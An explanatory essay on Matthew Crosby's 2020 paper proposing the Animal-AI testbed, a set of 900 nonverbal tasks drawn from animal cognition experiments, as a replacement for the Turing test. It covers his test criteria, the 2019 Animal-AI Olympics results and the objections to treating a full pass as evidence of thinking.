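# Matthew Crosby's "Building Thinking Machines by Solving Animal Cognition Tasks"

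## What did Crosby want to put in place of the Turing test, and why?

The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game, judges whether a machine can think by whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. In *Building Thinking Machines by Solving Animal Cognition Tasks* (2020), Matthew Crosby proposed instead a large and varied set of tasks without words, adapted from experiments on animals, which an artificial agent has to solve in a simulated world. Crosby argued that these tasks are a better stand-in than conversation for the question "Can machines think?" and that working on them is the best research path towards machines that think.

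The paper came out in August 2020 in *Minds and Machines* (volume 30, pages 589 to 615), in a special issue that Springer Professional lists as *Rethinking, Reworking and Revolutionising the Turing Test* (2020). Crosby was then a research fellow on the Kinds of Intelligence project of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and worked at Imperial College London in the lab of Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics. He later moved to the AI company DeepMind, according to the Centre's page *Matthew McGill*, which uses his current name. The University of Cambridge lists philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists among the project's members, four of whom were also Crosby's co-authors on the tests. The paper reflects this mix of disciplines, taking its tasks from comparative cognition (the experimental study of mental abilities across species) and the systems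 to be tested from machine learning.

### How Turing replaced the question

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a page. He thought it absurd to settle the question by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", since that would amount to something like a Gallup poll. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions both and reads their typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake one for the other, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

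Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would tell the players apart no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. He dismissed the original question, "Can machines think?", as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing chose typed communication deliberately, and counted it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, or in penalising it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. He also granted that a machine might lose the game because its thinking differed greatly from a person's. He replied only that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play well. On this account, a machine's success is evidence that it thinks, even though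 failure would prove little.

Philosophers have disagreed about how much passing the Turing test is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes several readings. The strongest is that passing is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence, and the weakest is that passing only makes it more probable that the machine is intelligent. Crosby's reading is close to the weakest. He called Turing's move a weak operationalisation, meaning that it replaces a vague question about a property, here thinking, with an empirical test that is a useful but fallible sign of that property, since things that don't think might pass and things that do might fail.

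Crosby credited this reading to an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which he dated to 1984 and which Dennett later reissued with a postscript (*Can Machines Think?*, reprinted in 2004). But the two used it differently. Dennett wrote that Turing meant the test as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper" and never as a tool for scientific psychology. Oscar Firschein quoted the passage in *Turing Tests* (1986), a post to an AI newsgroup. Dennett also thought the unrestricted test was strong enough if people used it well. Crosby wanted a goal for engineers to work towards, and a fallible measure is riskier as a goal than as a conversation-stopper.

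### What happens when people aim at the measure

Crosby illustrated the risk with an example about paintings. Suppose someone judges a painting's importance by whether it has hung in a gallery with at least *n* visitors a year. This might work as an informal guide. Once it becomes the official measure, however, an artist can make a painting count as important, whatever its quality, by using connections or by sticking it to the gallery wall without permission. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Crosby gave in its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

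Crosby thought the same had happened to the imitation game, and his example was the Loebner Prize, a long-running contest for conversational programs. He wrote that trying to win it is a very different goal from trying to build a thinking machine. The record of such contests supports his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a program named PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991 and that another, Eugene Goostman, fooled 33 per cent in 2014. It adds that both trials were very small and that fairly unsubtle questioning easily exposed the Loebner entrants.

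A good reply in the same entry is that programmers who game a prize contest discredit the contest, because everybody knows the prizes go to programs that have not passed the test Turing described. In that test, the interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine, and a fair estimate of the success rate would take many rounds. So the Loebner Prize does not show that the imitation game is a bad measure. It does show that a test used as a target needs some built-in protection against gaming, and two of Crosby's criteria are there mainly to provide it.

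### Five criteria for a good test

Crosby asked for five qualities in a test. Relevance, expansiveness and solvability by exemplars make it accurate by keeping it close to the property it stands in for. Unpredictability and actionable research make it useful in practice.

A test is relevant if a candidate can pass it only by using abilities that bear on the property being tested. Crosby's counterexample is a test of whether something *looks* as if it is thinking, which measures appearance instead of thought. Irrelevant demands can also make a candidate fail for reasons unrelated to thought. Turing's test avoids one such demand by using typed messages, so the judge can't mark a machine down for its appearance.

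Expansiveness means covering as many aspects of the property as possible. Crosby illustrates this with prime numbers. Every very large prime is odd, so oddness is relevant to being prime, but a test for oddness would also accept an enormous number of odd numbers that aren't prime. A test of only one component of thinking, however relevant, would likewise accept things that don't think.

An exemplar is something known to have the property being tested for. For thinking, the exemplars are humans and arguably other animals. As many exemplars as possible should pass the test, and as few things that lack the property as possible. Crosby considered a test that requires candidates to beat the strongest human players at the board game Go. Almost all humans would fail it, and AI systems that few people would call thinking machines already pass it, so its difficulty does not prevent false positives.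 A test that creatures of modest ability can pass probably does not demand much that is irrelevant to thinking. Crosby concluded that the bar should be low, which was one of his reasons for turning to animals.

Unpredictability guards against shortcuts, which are ways of passing a test without the ability it should detect. If builders know the questions in advance, they can store the answers, or the right sequence of actions, so that the machine passes without thinking. The imitation game defends against this by letting the judge ask for a poem, a view of recent politics or a guess about the future.

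A test leads to actionable research if it gives builders a plan they can work on. Crosby thought this might be the most important quality for a test of machine thinking, because Turing's question, "Can machines think?", is about machines that may exist one day. A test that nothing could ever pass would be useless for answering it. He contrasted this with animal psychology, where researchers want to know what existing creatures can do and don't plan to engineer new ones to pass the test.

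These demands can conflict. A broader test covers more of thinking, but fewer exemplars will pass all of it. Anything that helps builders prepare for a test also makes the test easier to predict. To address this second problem, Crosby copied school examinations, where everyone knows the syllabus but the questions are kept secret.

He judged the imitation game against all five in words, without numbers. His verdicts come to roughly this:

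| Criterion | Imitation game | Crosby's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Partial | Typing takes appearance out of the judgement, but a judge who only exchanges pleasantries tests no thought, and physical intelligence mostly drops out |
| Expansiveness | Good in principle | The judge may ask anything that fits in writing, but the test is only as broad as the questions the judge does ask |
| Solvability by exemplars | Poor | The bar is average human performance, and language keeps out other animals |
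| Unpredictability | Good in principle | The judge chooses the questions freely, but builders can hardcode answers for a predictable judge |
| Actionable research | Mixed | The game inspired progress in AI, but seventy years of work produced no thinking machine |

Better judges would fix much of this, but not the low mark for exemplars. Crosby's conclusion rests mainly on that mark, since he wrote that the imitation game scores badly "primarily because it sets the bar too high".

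Crosby's argument for that mark rests partly on a shaky claim, that a bar at average human performance excludes roughly half of all humans. The only average in Turing's forecast is the average *interrogator*, and the benchmark is how often the interrogator errs when a man plays. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had made a similar claim in 1995, on the ground that the interrogator must label one of the two players in each round as the machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, an interrogator's mistaking a person for a machine shows nothing about that person's intelligence.

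A test in typed language still excludes every nonhuman animal and every young child. Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. Turing claimed only that if a machine converses like a person, we have good grounds for calling it intelligent, so he could accept that many thinking creatures would fail. But leaving those creatures out is a loss for someone who hopes to learn how to build a thinking machine by looking at simpler ones that evolution has already produced.

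### The case for building from the bottom up

Crosby believed that the reliance on language had also led AI research to start in the wrong place. He distinguished a top-down approach, which starts from language and abstract reasoning, from a bottom-up one, which starts from perception and action. His example of the top-down approach was purely symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Symbolic AI models the higher functions in isolation, but in living things, the only known thinkers, those functions developed on top of senses, bodies and the ability to predict what will happen next.

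Crosby drew on active inference, a theory on which organisms build predictive models of the world and act so as to best explain their sensory input. He said openly that he was assuming this theory, and the wider family of views that tie thinking to interaction with an environment, rather than arguing for them. Readers who believe that a system with no body and no senses could think will consider the imitation game more relevant than he did.

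According to Crosby, Turing left perception out because machine vision looked hopelessly difficult in 1950. Turing estimated the brain's storage capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, favoured the lower figures, and guessed that most of it held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for "the higher types of thinking". He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game well needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man", so on his estimates conversation needed much less storage than vision.

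Later experience supported Turing's view of which part was harder. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at adult level in draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Crosby found this unsurprising, because sensing and moving had evolved over a far longer period than abstract thought.

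By 2020, in Crosby's account, machines had become able to learn from pixels through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding or penalizing the results of its actions. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues combined this technique with deep neural networks to produce a system that played Atari video games at a human level from the screen images. Other groups had moved on to simulated 3D worlds, and one had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The images were still far coarser than what reaches an animal's eye, and Crosby described the bottom-up approach as "at least conceivable" and only beginning to show promise in more sophisticated settings. But the top-down approach had not produced a thinking machine in seventy years, and he thought it was time to try the bottom-up one.

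Crosby's engineering argument is stronger than his historical one. Turing ended his paper by considering two places to start: a very abstract activity such as chess, or a machine with "the best sense organs that money can buy" that would learn English much as a child does. He thought that "both approaches should be tried", so he did not prescribe a top-down programme. He also sketched a child-machine that would learn from rewards and punishments, and Crosby praised this suggestion for its foresight. Turing thought nobody need be too concerned about giving the machine legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller. Crosby asserted that the imitation game influenced symbolic AI but did not trace that influence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little evidence that any serious thinker took the game to define the field.

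Crosby's recommendation doesn't depend on the history. It was also not entirely new, since the encyclopedia names Rodney Brooks's 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* as a clear precursor. Developments since 2020 are a stronger challenge to it, because language models, AI systems that learn chiefly by predicting text, have taken a language-based approach much further than anyone had by then.

### Thinking machines and general AI

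Crosby proposed the Animal-AI testbed, a set of 900 tests in a simulated 3D arena that AI agents had already attempted in a 2019 competition. He claimed that it meets the five criteria better than the imitation game does, and that solving it should be the next step towards building machines that think. He treated it, like Turing's test, as a fallible marker of thought rather than a definition of it.

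Crosby was much more reserved about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can cope with a very wide range of tasks. He wrote in his conclusion that if AGI is the goal, it is unclear whether the route goes through these tasks at all. Solving them does not directly help with chess, Go, or working with long sequences of symbols. He suggested only that the physical skills many animals have might be a necessary component of AGI, and that their absence might have been holding AI back.

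The two claims are easy to confuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so when it cites Crosby's paper as an example of a view about the most likely path to general intelligence. Different evidence bears on each claim. Suppose an AI system became extremely capable at mathematics, programming and much else without ever mastering the animal tasks. That would be strong evidence against the idea that general AI has to master them first. It would be evidence against what Crosby asserted only for someone who also accepts that the system thinks.

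## How are animal experiments turned into tests for machines, and how did the first entrants do?

Researchers who study animal minds often put food where an animal can get it only by using the ability they want to test. The Animal-AI environment, which Crosby and five colleagues released in 2019, copies this set-up in software. It is a simulated 3D arena with a set of objects and simple physics, and the AI agent's task is always to collect food. The group used it to build a set of tests called the Animal-AI testbed. AI agents first took these tests in that year's Animal-AI Olympics, without having seen them beforehand.

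### The arena and its rules

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the arena as a square floor, 40 units on each side, with a wooden fence around it. The agent is a sphere one unit across. At each time step it receives a colour image from a single forward-facing camera, along with its own speed in three directions. It then pushes forwards, backwards or not at all, and turns six degrees left, right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. It can't jump or grip anything, but it can climb ramps and push some objects by driving into them.

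Test designers fill the arena with objects from a fixed set. Walls, tunnels and ramps don't move, and some walls and tunnels are transparent. Boxes and U-shaped or L-shaped pieces move when the agent pushes them. Food is spherical, and a sphere is worth as many points as its diameter, from 1 to 5. Green food adds points and ends the episode. Yellow food also adds points, but it ends the episode only if it was the last food in the arena. Red spheres subtract points and end the episode. Orange patches of floor subtract points for as long as the agent stays on them, and red patches subtract one point and end the episode.

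The agent also loses 1/*T* of a point at every step, where *T* is the step limit, so an agent that collects nothing finishes with −1. Suppose the limit is 500 steps and the arena holds a yellow sphere worth 1 point and a green sphere worth 2. An agent that goes straight to the green sphere and reaches it after 50 steps finishes with 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, while one that collects the yellow sphere first and reaches the green one after 250 steps finishes with 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

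Each test has a pass mark. If it were 2, the first of these agents would fail and the second would pass. According to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), an agent generally passes if it collects as much food as possible within the time limit. For example, in a maze with six arms and food at the end of each, it has to collect all six pieces (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*).

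In animal laboratories, experimenters often intervene during a trial, perhaps to close a door or to end the trial once the animal has chosen. In the testbed, a single file sets where everything starts, and after that only the agent's actions and the physics change anything. Crosby gave fairness as the reason. Entrants did not know the tests, but they could rely on everything in them to follow from objects and physics their agents had already encountered.

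This rule made some animal experiments awkward to copy, so the designers devised workarounds. To force a choice, they start the agent on a raised blue platform with food on either side. The agent can drop off the platform but can't climb back, so its first choice is final. To hide something for a while, they black out the camera image for a set number of steps, where an animal experimenter would put up a screen.

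The neatest workaround copies a 1999 study by Roger Hughes and Christine Blight, who trained fish to collect food from an eight-armed maze. Fish that had landmarks seemed to remember where they had been, while those without followed a rule, such as visiting every third arm. Temporarily closing the arms mid-trial disrupted only the fish without landmarks. In the simulated version, a box starts high above the arena and lands in the centre of the maze about halfway through the time limit, so the interruption is part of the starting layout.

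### Twelve categories, or ten levels

The testbed has 300 tasks in three variants each. The variants differ in small ways, such as where the agent starts, which makes it harder to pass all three by luck. Crosby and colleagues sort the 900 tests into 12 categories:

| Category | Tests | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | Deal with each kind of object on its own |
| Y-mazes | 69 | Choose between two visible arms |
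| Detour tasks | 45 | Go round a barrier, or round to the open end of a cylinder |
| Radial mazes | 54 | Collect food from several arms without wasting time on repeats |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | Work out where food must be from where it is not |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | Leave one reward alone until a better total is available |
| Support and gravity | 27 | Predict where falling or propped-up food will end up |
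| Object permanence | 90 | Go after food that has moved out of sight |
| Numerosity | 90 | Choose the side with more food |
| Tool use | 126 | Push objects in order to get at food |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | Cope with changed colours or odd surroundings |
| Internal models | 90 | Carry on when the lights go out |

The introductory tests look trivial, but they help interpret results on the others. Crosby wrote that if an agent reaches food by climbing several ramps in a row but fails with only one, its success was probably luck. The last two categories come from AI research rather than animal studies.

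Later studies divide the same 900 tests differently. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) lists ten levels of 90 tests each, from food retrieval to causal reasoning, and the 2019 entrants also saw their scores under ten headings. These levels don't match the categories. The Preferences level, for instance, contains both Y-mazes and delayed gratification, so category scores and level scores are not directly comparable, even when the names are similar.

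### Three tests in detail

The cylinder test comes from research on self-control. The animal first gets used to taking food from a cylinder whose open end faces it. The experimenter then presents a transparent cylinder side-on. The animal can see the food through the wall but must first move away from it to reach it through one of the ends. Evan MacLean and colleagues used the task in a 2014 study of many species. Crosby noted that many animals pass, although results can vary even within one species.

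The cylinder test should defeat an agent that simply heads straight for whatever looks like food. In the 2019 competition, the best agent passed seven of the nine cylinder tests, failing only the two hardest. When it hit the side of the cylinder, it immediately tried a new route, and in those seven tests it found the opening. Other agents kept bumping into the side until time ran out, as some animals do. But a pass is weaker evidence of self-control than it may seem, because the pass mark depends on the food the agent collects. An agent that hits the wall and then tries something else can pass as well as one that goes round from the start.

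The delayed gratification test is based on a 2002 study by Michael Beran, in which four chimpanzees and an orangutan waited to take a bowl of food while more was slowly added to it. In the simulated version, green food lies within easy reach under a set of rails, and yellow food rolls slowly down the rails towards the agent. Taking the green food ends the episode, so to pass, the agent has to wait for the yellow food to drop and collect it before taking the green.

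An agent that grabs any food it can reach should fail this test. Crosby admitted that once people know the task, they can think of ways to pass it without any foresight, but he thought this was almost impossible while the task was secret. That seems too strong, because entrants knew that green food ends an episode and yellow food usually does not. "Never touch green while there is yellow in view" was therefore a sensible rule to teach an agent even without knowing the task, and it would help a lot on this test.

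The hardest of the three is the Box Bridge, adapted from experiments the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described in 1917, in which chimpanzees used boxes to reach bananas. The agent can see food but can't reach it. A ramp would lead to the food if not for a gap, which the agent can fill by pushing a box into place. According to Crosby, the agent has to recognise that the food is out of reach, that the ramp might help but doesn't yet, and that moving the box would change this. It has to do all this before time runs out.

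Crosby wrote that it would be relatively easy to train an agent on the Box Bridge if the task were known, and nothing in the arena prevents this. An agent that has practised the task could pass without reasoning, so the test shows reasoning only if the task is new to the agent.

### A published syllabus and unseen questions

The tests therefore depend largely on secrecy. In *The Animal AI Olympics*, their 2019 announcement of the competition, Crosby, Beyret and Halina wrote that the participants, like the animals, would not know the exact tasks in advance. Entrants got the complete environment and could build and train on any arenas they liked. They also got the syllabus, which GoodAI, a company that sponsored the competition, described as a list of category names with brief descriptions. When they submitted an agent to the private server, they saw only its score in each category.

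Such a test is called out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the examples a system trained on. Crosby gives the example of an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can score very well on any number of similar pictures by checking whether the background is green or yellow, but a picture of a camel on grass will expose this shortcut. That test is fair because camels do sometimes stand on grass, whereas asking the classifier to read the word "camel" would not be fair.

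A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows how misleading familiar tests can be. They trained two agents with the same algorithm. One practised only on randomly generated 2×2 mazes, and the other on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. They then tried both on four kinds of maze:

| Test maze | Trained on 2×2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 99% | 64% |
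| 3×3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

Judged on 2×2 mazes alone, the first agent looks like a near-perfect navigator and the second looks mediocre, but they perform about the same on the circular maze.

Teams couldn't see the competition's tests, but they could still tune their agents to them by submitting many times and keeping the changes that raised their scores. The private server ran more than 500,000 tests over the four months. Teams saw only their category scores, so this method was crude, and the results below suggest that it didn't get anyone far in the harder categories.

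After the competition the group published all 900 tests. Crosby conceded that the testbed had therefore lost its unpredictability and become subject to Goodhart's law, and that it "no longer constitutes a good operationalisation". He defended the release as the fastest way to get research going, and promised a new set of hidden tests for 2021, including scenarios that needed steps of reasoning absent from the original set. Cooperrider (2020), who interviewed him that April for the podcast *Many Minds*, also mentioned plans for another Olympics in 2021.

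There is no sign that the hidden tests ever appeared. Ecosyste.ms' *Animal-AI 3* (2021), a copy of the project's code page up to version 3.0.1, offers the original 900 tasks, and its version history mentions neither new hidden tests nor a second competition. In 2025 Voudouris and colleagues were still using the original 900. They also list much larger collections, including over 12,000 tasks on object permanence, but anyone can download these. They trained two of their agents on one of the three variants of each of the 300 tasks, then tested them on all three. This is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, but it means the agents had already seen some of the test tasks.

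This matters for Crosby's argument because unpredictability is one of the five qualities on which he ranked the testbed above the imitation game. He says the testbed was unpredictable in 2019 but lost that quality on release. Anyone can restore it by writing new arenas in the same environment and keeping them private. But anyone interpreting a high score on the public tests today would need to check closely what the agent had trained on.

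### What happened in 2019

About 60 teams worked on their agents for four months, competing for over $30,000 in prizes. Most used deep reinforcement learning, the technique used by the Atari-playing system of 2015. Denys Makoviichuk, who entered as Trrrrr, won, and the teams ironbar and Sirius came second and third.

Crosby and colleagues describe the winning method as a repeated cycle of training, testing and adjustment. Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, leaving some details to vary at random, and trained an agent in them. He then watched how it behaved on his own test set and adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards to correct what went wrong. He used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. One part of the network processed the image and another kept a memory of earlier steps. According to Voudouris and colleagues, the agent trained for 70 million steps,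 compared with 20 million for ironbar's.

One of his adjustments was a small reward for upward movement, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helped on several tests, but the agent was relying on a habit rather than an ability. Crosby observed that the top three agents had between them learned how to use ramps but not when.

Crosby's paper reports that the top agents passed 40 per cent of the tests, while Crosby himself, playing at a keyboard, passed 100 per cent. A simple program he wrote by hand passed 34 per cent. It was a slightly more sophisticated version of a Braitenberg vehicle, a machine whose sensors steer its motors directly, and it reacted only to green, yellow and red. At the halfway point of the competition, Beyret and colleagues reported that the agents had already reached around 40 per cent, so the second half seems to have added little to the top score.

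The competition paper breaks the results down by category. Its baseline is also a hand-written program, which compares the colours in the left and right halves of the image and steers towards food and away from danger. The baseline's category scores, weighted by the number of tests, average about 28 per cent, so it is probably not the program that scored 34 per cent.

| Category | Hand-written baseline | Best entrant |
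|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Y-mazes | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Detour tasks | 0% | 31.1% |
| Radial mazes | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| Spatial elimination | 0% | 25.9% |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 25.6% |
| Numerosity | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Weak generalisation | 26.7% | 54.4% |
| Internal models | 28.9% | 57.8% |

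For detours, Crosby's own paper gives a best score of 33 per cent instead of 31.1, probably because it leaves out the nine tests that involve a cylinder. The best agent passed 12 of the other 36, which is 33 per cent. The competition paper includes the cylinder tests, and its best score is 14 out of 45, or 31.1 per cent.

The gap between 40 and 34 per cent is about 54 tests out of 900, a small gain for four months of work by 60 teams. Crosby explained that the top agents passed roughly the tests that could be solved by a rule like "head towards yellow and green and away from red", with some small improvements. If so, the agents had mostly spent tens of millions of steps learning something that a person can write in a few lines.

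I think that is broadly right, but the overall score makes the trained agents look worse than they were. The colour rule can't take an agent round an obstacle, and it scored nothing on detours, spatial elimination or object permanence. The best entrants passed between a quarter and a third of the tests in each of these categories, so they had learned something beyond the colour rule. But they were far from reliable. Crosby suggested 90 per cent as a plausible mark for a robust solution, and outside the introductory tests and the mazes, even the best agents did not pass all variants of a task.

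Some of the middling scores are weaker evidence of ability than they appear. If a numerosity test balances the larger amount between two sides, an agent that always goes left will pick it about half the time, so a best score of 50 per cent is no evidence that any agent could compare quantities. The baseline's 32.1 per cent on delayed gratification likewise suggests that an agent can pass a fair number of those tests without intending to wait.

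The failures need to be interpreted just as carefully. On the support and gravity tests, the entrants that beat the baseline overall averaged 30.6 per cent, compared with the baseline's 40.7. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many did not recognise food in the top half of their field of view, most likely because they had trained with food on the ground. Since those agents didn't recognise the food, we can't tell from their scores whether they would have understood where it was going to fall.

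## Would a machine that passed every test be thinking?

The top agents of 2019 passed about 40 per cent of the Animal-AI testbed. Crosby claimed that an agent able to solve all of it would be a thinking machine, and his case for using the tests as a stand-in for Turing's question depends on that claim. He made the argument in pieces across the paper. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. All the thinkers we know of are living things, and their thinking rests on abilities to predict what will happen in a physical world and to act in it.
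2. The testbed samples a wide range of those abilities, from getting round obstacles to choosing the right tool.
3. An agent that passed every test, working from camera images in situations it had never met, would have those abilities.
4. It would be hard to deny that something with all those abilities thinks.
5. So passing every test is an acceptable marker of thinking in machines.

Crosby assumed Step 1 without arguing for it. It comes from embodied cognition, a family of views in which thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts, not only on calculation inside the head. Crosby favoured the versions in which a creature also has an internal model of its surroundings.

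According to the theory of active inference, an organism that wrongly predicts what it will sense can reduce the mismatch by revising its model or by acting to make the prediction come true. Someone feeling for a light switch in the dark expects to touch it at a certain height. If their hand meets bare wall, they can change their mind about where the switch is or move their hand until they find it. On this theory, there is no sharp line between dealing with the physical world and thinking about it, so tests of physical interaction are relevant to thinking.

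For readers who reserve the word "thought" for higher functions, Crosby pointed out that the testbed includes tests of abilities many people find exceptional in animals, such as waiting for a larger reward, adding up food that is out of sight, and using tools.

To conclude that an agent thinks, we only need to accept that working out where hidden food must be is *one kind* of thinking, not that all thinking grows out of such abilities. Crosby needs the broader embodied view mainly to argue that a conversation test misses something every known thinker has, and that starting from perception is the best way to build a thinking machine.

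The weaker step is step 3, which infers from passing the tests that an agent has the abilities. A pass in the testbed means only that the agent collected enough food in time. Crosby made this inference quickly when he listed ten things that an agent "could" do if it passed everything, such as taking account of objects that have gone out of sight. He also compared the internal models behind such behaviour to the philosopher Fred Adams's criterion that a cognitive system's models must have content of their own, not just content that an observer reads into them. No test score can show that an agent's models meet this criterion.

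### A fallible marker that compels a conclusion

Crosby presented the testbed as a fallible marker, but he also wrote that solving all the tests "would necessitate the conclusion that the agent is a thinking machine". These claims contradict each other as stated, because a perfect score on a fallible marker can make it likely that the agent thinks but can't prove it.

The best way to repair the argument is to read Crosby as claiming that an agent that really had all ten abilities would be thinking, and that passing the tests is good but imperfect evidence that it has them. Most of what Crosby wrote fits this reading.

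A second tension appears in his conclusion. He wrote there that if an entrant had solved the testbed in 2019, the likely explanation would have been a flaw in the design, and not the unexpected existence of thinking machines. This can sound as if no result would ever count in a machine's favour. But it is reasonable to weigh a surprising result against how unlikely it was beforehand. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a thinking machine would pass everything nine times in ten, and an unthinking one would pass through some shortcut one time in a hundred. If the chance that a given entrant thinks was one in a thousand before the contest, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass as

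(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent. If the chance beforehand had been one in ten, the same pass would have raised it to about 91 per cent.

So Crosby could consistently distrust a pass in 2019 and trust one later. But then the verdict depends heavily on what people already believed about the machine, and he did not explain what besides the score should change that belief. Two people who start far apart on whether a system could think may still disagree after it has passed every test. Crosby also had a more modest position, that work on a good test ends either with a thinking machine or with a better position from which to tackle the original question. That claim is much easier to defend, and it doesn't require a pass to force anyone to conclude that the machine thinks.

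### The objections Crosby answered

Nobody seems to have published a sustained rebuttal of the paper. Works that cite it mostly use it as support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites it in passing for the idea that animal research can guide AI testing. Torresan and Baltieri (2024) cite it in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* when they recommend animal protocols for AI, which they think could become a standard benchmark for causal reasoning. Neither work examines whether an agent that passed every test would be thinking. The fullest list of objections to the claim that it would be is therefore Crosby's own.

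Crosby first considered the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's argument that creatures without language can think in sophisticated ways about their physical surroundings, but that certain second-order thoughts, which are thoughts about thoughts, require language. Crosby conceded that some human thinking is impossible without language. He replied that the question was whether machines can think, and that a machine that does only part of what humans do would be enough to answer yes.

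This reply works, and Bermúdez's view supports it, since he allows that thinking about the physical world is thinking. But it also helps Crosby's opponents, because if part of human thinking is enough, a machine that could reason only in words should count as thinking too. To resist that, Crosby has to say that thought can develop only in something that interacts with a world. He mentions this as a common argument, but it brings back the assumption he chose not to defend.

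Other objections concern abilities that the testbed leaves out. Crosby admitted that it never requires an agent to learn anything new during a test, because the agent can know the properties of every object in advance. He answered that familiar objects can still form unfamiliar contraptions, as when six walls make a ramp that food slowly rolls down. Predicting how such a contraption will behave is a fair test of reasoning, but an agent could pass it without being able to learn anything after its training. Such an agent would be very unlike an animal, but it might still be thinking. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, and we don't conclude that they have stopped thinking.

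Crosby said only that if social understanding is truly necessary for thought, then his list of ten abilities has failed to convince, which just restates the disagreement. He could have given a better answer from the animal literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many cephalopods live short and solitary lives, yet cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when. Anyone who counts that as thinking has a reason to doubt that thought needs a social life.

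Crosby deliberately kept the agent's body very simple. He thought that the interactions open to an agent matter more than its shape, and that a complicated body would make even the easy tests too hard to be useful for research. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, have since built a version in which the agent has four legs and eight joints. They had to add an introductory level in which the agent just learns to reach food straight ahead of it, which supports Crosby's worry about difficulty. They also added a level on rough ground to test how well the agent controls its body. The paper reports no scores, so we can't tell from it whether legs affect how an agent reasons.

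### Human thought, animal thought and "one cognition"

Some researchers hold that only humans think, or at least that human thought differs in kind from anything in other animals. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for such a discontinuity in 2008. If they are right, mastering animal tasks might still leave a machine far from human thought.

Crosby gave three replies. First, he said he was borrowing the ideas behind the animal experiments and did not need to accept anyone's conclusions about what the animals understood. Second, he pointed out that no species, not even a great ape, has passed all the tests, whereas his standard requires one agent to pass them all. Third, he quoted Penn and colleagues' own statement that the gap between humans and animals "must have evolved largely through incremental, Darwinian processes", and suggested that an agent which solved the testbed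 might therefore need only incremental additions to reach the full range of human thought.

The first reply is sound, but the last is weak, because many small steps can still cover an enormous distance, and engineers can't infer how many remain from the fact that evolution took them.

The reply about a single agent makes a perfect score more impressive, but it conflicts with Crosby's requirement that the bar be low. Each task is easy for some animal, according to the studies he drew on, but the only known thinkers to have passed the whole set are human. Crosby thought this was largely because nobody had tested animals on the full set, and he mentioned work on letting them play through joysticks or virtual reality.

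There is also reason to expect that animals would not pass every test. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no "one cognition" that some species have more of than others. In their view, skills such as tool use, cooperation and seeing things from another's perspective evolve independently under the pressures each species faces, so a species can be outstanding in one area and poor in another.

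Bräuer and colleagues give the human pointing gesture as an example of a misleading test. Researchers hide food, point to it, and see whether an animal follows the gesture. Domesticated animals do, but apes mostly don't unless they have had a lot of contact with people. Bräuer and colleagues find this unsurprising, because apes compete with one another for food and would not expect anyone to tell them where it is. The test measures how well a species fits a human habit, so it would be a mistake to use it to rank species by intelligence.

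If an agent can have one skill without having others, passing one kind of task is little evidence that it would pass another, so a test of thinking has to be broad, as Crosby's is. But in that case, a total score out of 900 does not measure how much of a single thing called thinking an agent has. It adds up separate skills, and the people who chose the tasks decided how much each would count. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead proposes a separate test for each species, so that an artificial beaver has to build dams and an artificial squirrel has to jump through trees.

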